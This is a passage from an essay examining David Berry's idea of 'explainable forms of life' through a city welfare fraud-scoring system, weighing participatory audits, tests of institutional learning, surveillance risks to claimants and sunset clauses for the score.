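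People also change their behavior because of a system, often in ways that its data doesn't show. For example, a claimant might refuse to let her brother sleep on her sofa after his divorce because a second name at her address might look bad. The city would record one resident and no late reports, which would count as a perfect result in the scoring, but it would have no record that her brother still needed somewhere to sleep.

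To find out such things, the city could pay a group of claimants, caseworkers and housing staff to trace a claim through the month from the form's arrival to the payment. At each stage they would note what the software does, what people do because of it, and who could change either. They might move the deadline, rewrite the form or ask the council to remove the shared address from the model. This would be closer to the participation Berry hopes for than an annual public hearing where officials present their own explanation and residents comment on it.

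It would also be slow and expensive, and would demand the most time from people who may have little of it. It also carries a political risk, because if everyone has helped to explain and adjust the practice, it may be unclear whom to blame when it goes wrong. The one-page statement, by contrast, names a committee chair. If a city can fund only one of the two, it should publish the one-page statement.

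### How anyone would know it had worked

Berry's article gives no test for distinguishing an explainable form of life from an ordinary one described in friendlier terms. Without a test, any supplier could use the phrase in its marketing. Berry is aware of this danger. In *Vector Theory*, he recalls how businesses adopted the vocabulary of Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, philosophers who wrote about escaping from fixed hierarchies. Consultants began to praise companies' platforms as "rhizomatic", and business schools turned "deterritorialisation" into "disruption".

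Jaeggi suggests the most promising criterion, which is whether people can notice that a practice is failing and learn from it. In the welfare case, if the mailroom loses a batch of forms, one could measure how many days pass before anyone outside the mailroom finds out, how long it takes to restore people's scores, and whether the same thing happens the next winter. A city that corrects the mistake in a fortnight has a better claim to the phrase "explainable form of life" than one that corrects it only after a court case, which CK needed over her phone contract.

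Speed is not enough, because the city might become very good at finding lost forms without ever reconsidering whether it should score claimants. It might also quickly get better at catching people over trivial errors. A second test would therefore be whether claimants have ever forced the removal of a part of the score that officials wanted to keep. This would not prove that the resulting practice was good, since claimants can be wrong too, but it would show that their understanding of the practice had given them some power over it.

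### Whose life gets explained

Berry often writes about what "we" need and about human flourishing, without saying who decides what counts as flourishing. The claimant wants to be left alone, the caseworker wants fewer files, and a neighbour who pays high taxes may want more investigations. All three take part in the same practice but might give incompatible accounts of what is wrong with it. Jaeggi's approach can accommodate such disagreement better than Berry's "we", because it treats conflict within a form of life as a sign of where the problems are. The group that went through a month of a claim would not have to agree. It could record why claimants and caseworkers disagree about the deadline.

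A more worrying version of this objection is that making people's lives more explainable to an institution can increase its power over them, even if everyone involved hoped for the opposite. People on low incomes often get by through arrangements that they would rather not explain to a city council. They might mind a neighbour's children for cash, or use a cousin's address for post because letters go missing from the hallway. If researchers described this form of life in full, fraud investigators would be among the people most interested in reading the description.

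The best reply is to be stricter about what needs explaining. If explainable forms of life are ways of living whose *computational* parts people can understand and change, then the city has to explain the score, the form and the threshold, but the claimant does not have to explain the cousin. This directs scrutiny at the city, as "studying up" would. Claimants who took part in the group would also need control over what it wrote down. The phrase "explainable forms of life" is slightly unfortunate because it suggests that people must account for their lives.

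### When people get used to a system

An explanation may also help a practice survive. People who understand why a rule exists may find it easier to live with and may stop asking whether it should exist. A city that has spent a year explaining its fraud score will be reluctant to scrap it, and claimants who helped rewrite the form may feel awkward about campaigning against the whole scheme. Berry acknowledges a similar risk when he warns that an economic system can absorb people's resistance to it. The risk also applies to Mastodon and repairable computers, since people can become attached to a badly run server because it is theirs.

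Acceptance is sometimes the right result, as when claimants stop resenting a deadline because they understand that it exists so that everybody gets paid before the rent is due. The objection applies to explanations that make a practice seem inevitable. To avoid this, an explanation would have to cover how the city managed before it had the model, how other cities manage now, and what it would cost to stop using it. Berry's stated aim of keeping open the possibility of making things "otherwise" requires at least that much.

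It also requires a time when someone could choose differently. The council could let the fraud score lapse every two years unless councillors voted to keep it. Officials would then have to explain the score to councillors, who could end its use by not renewing it.
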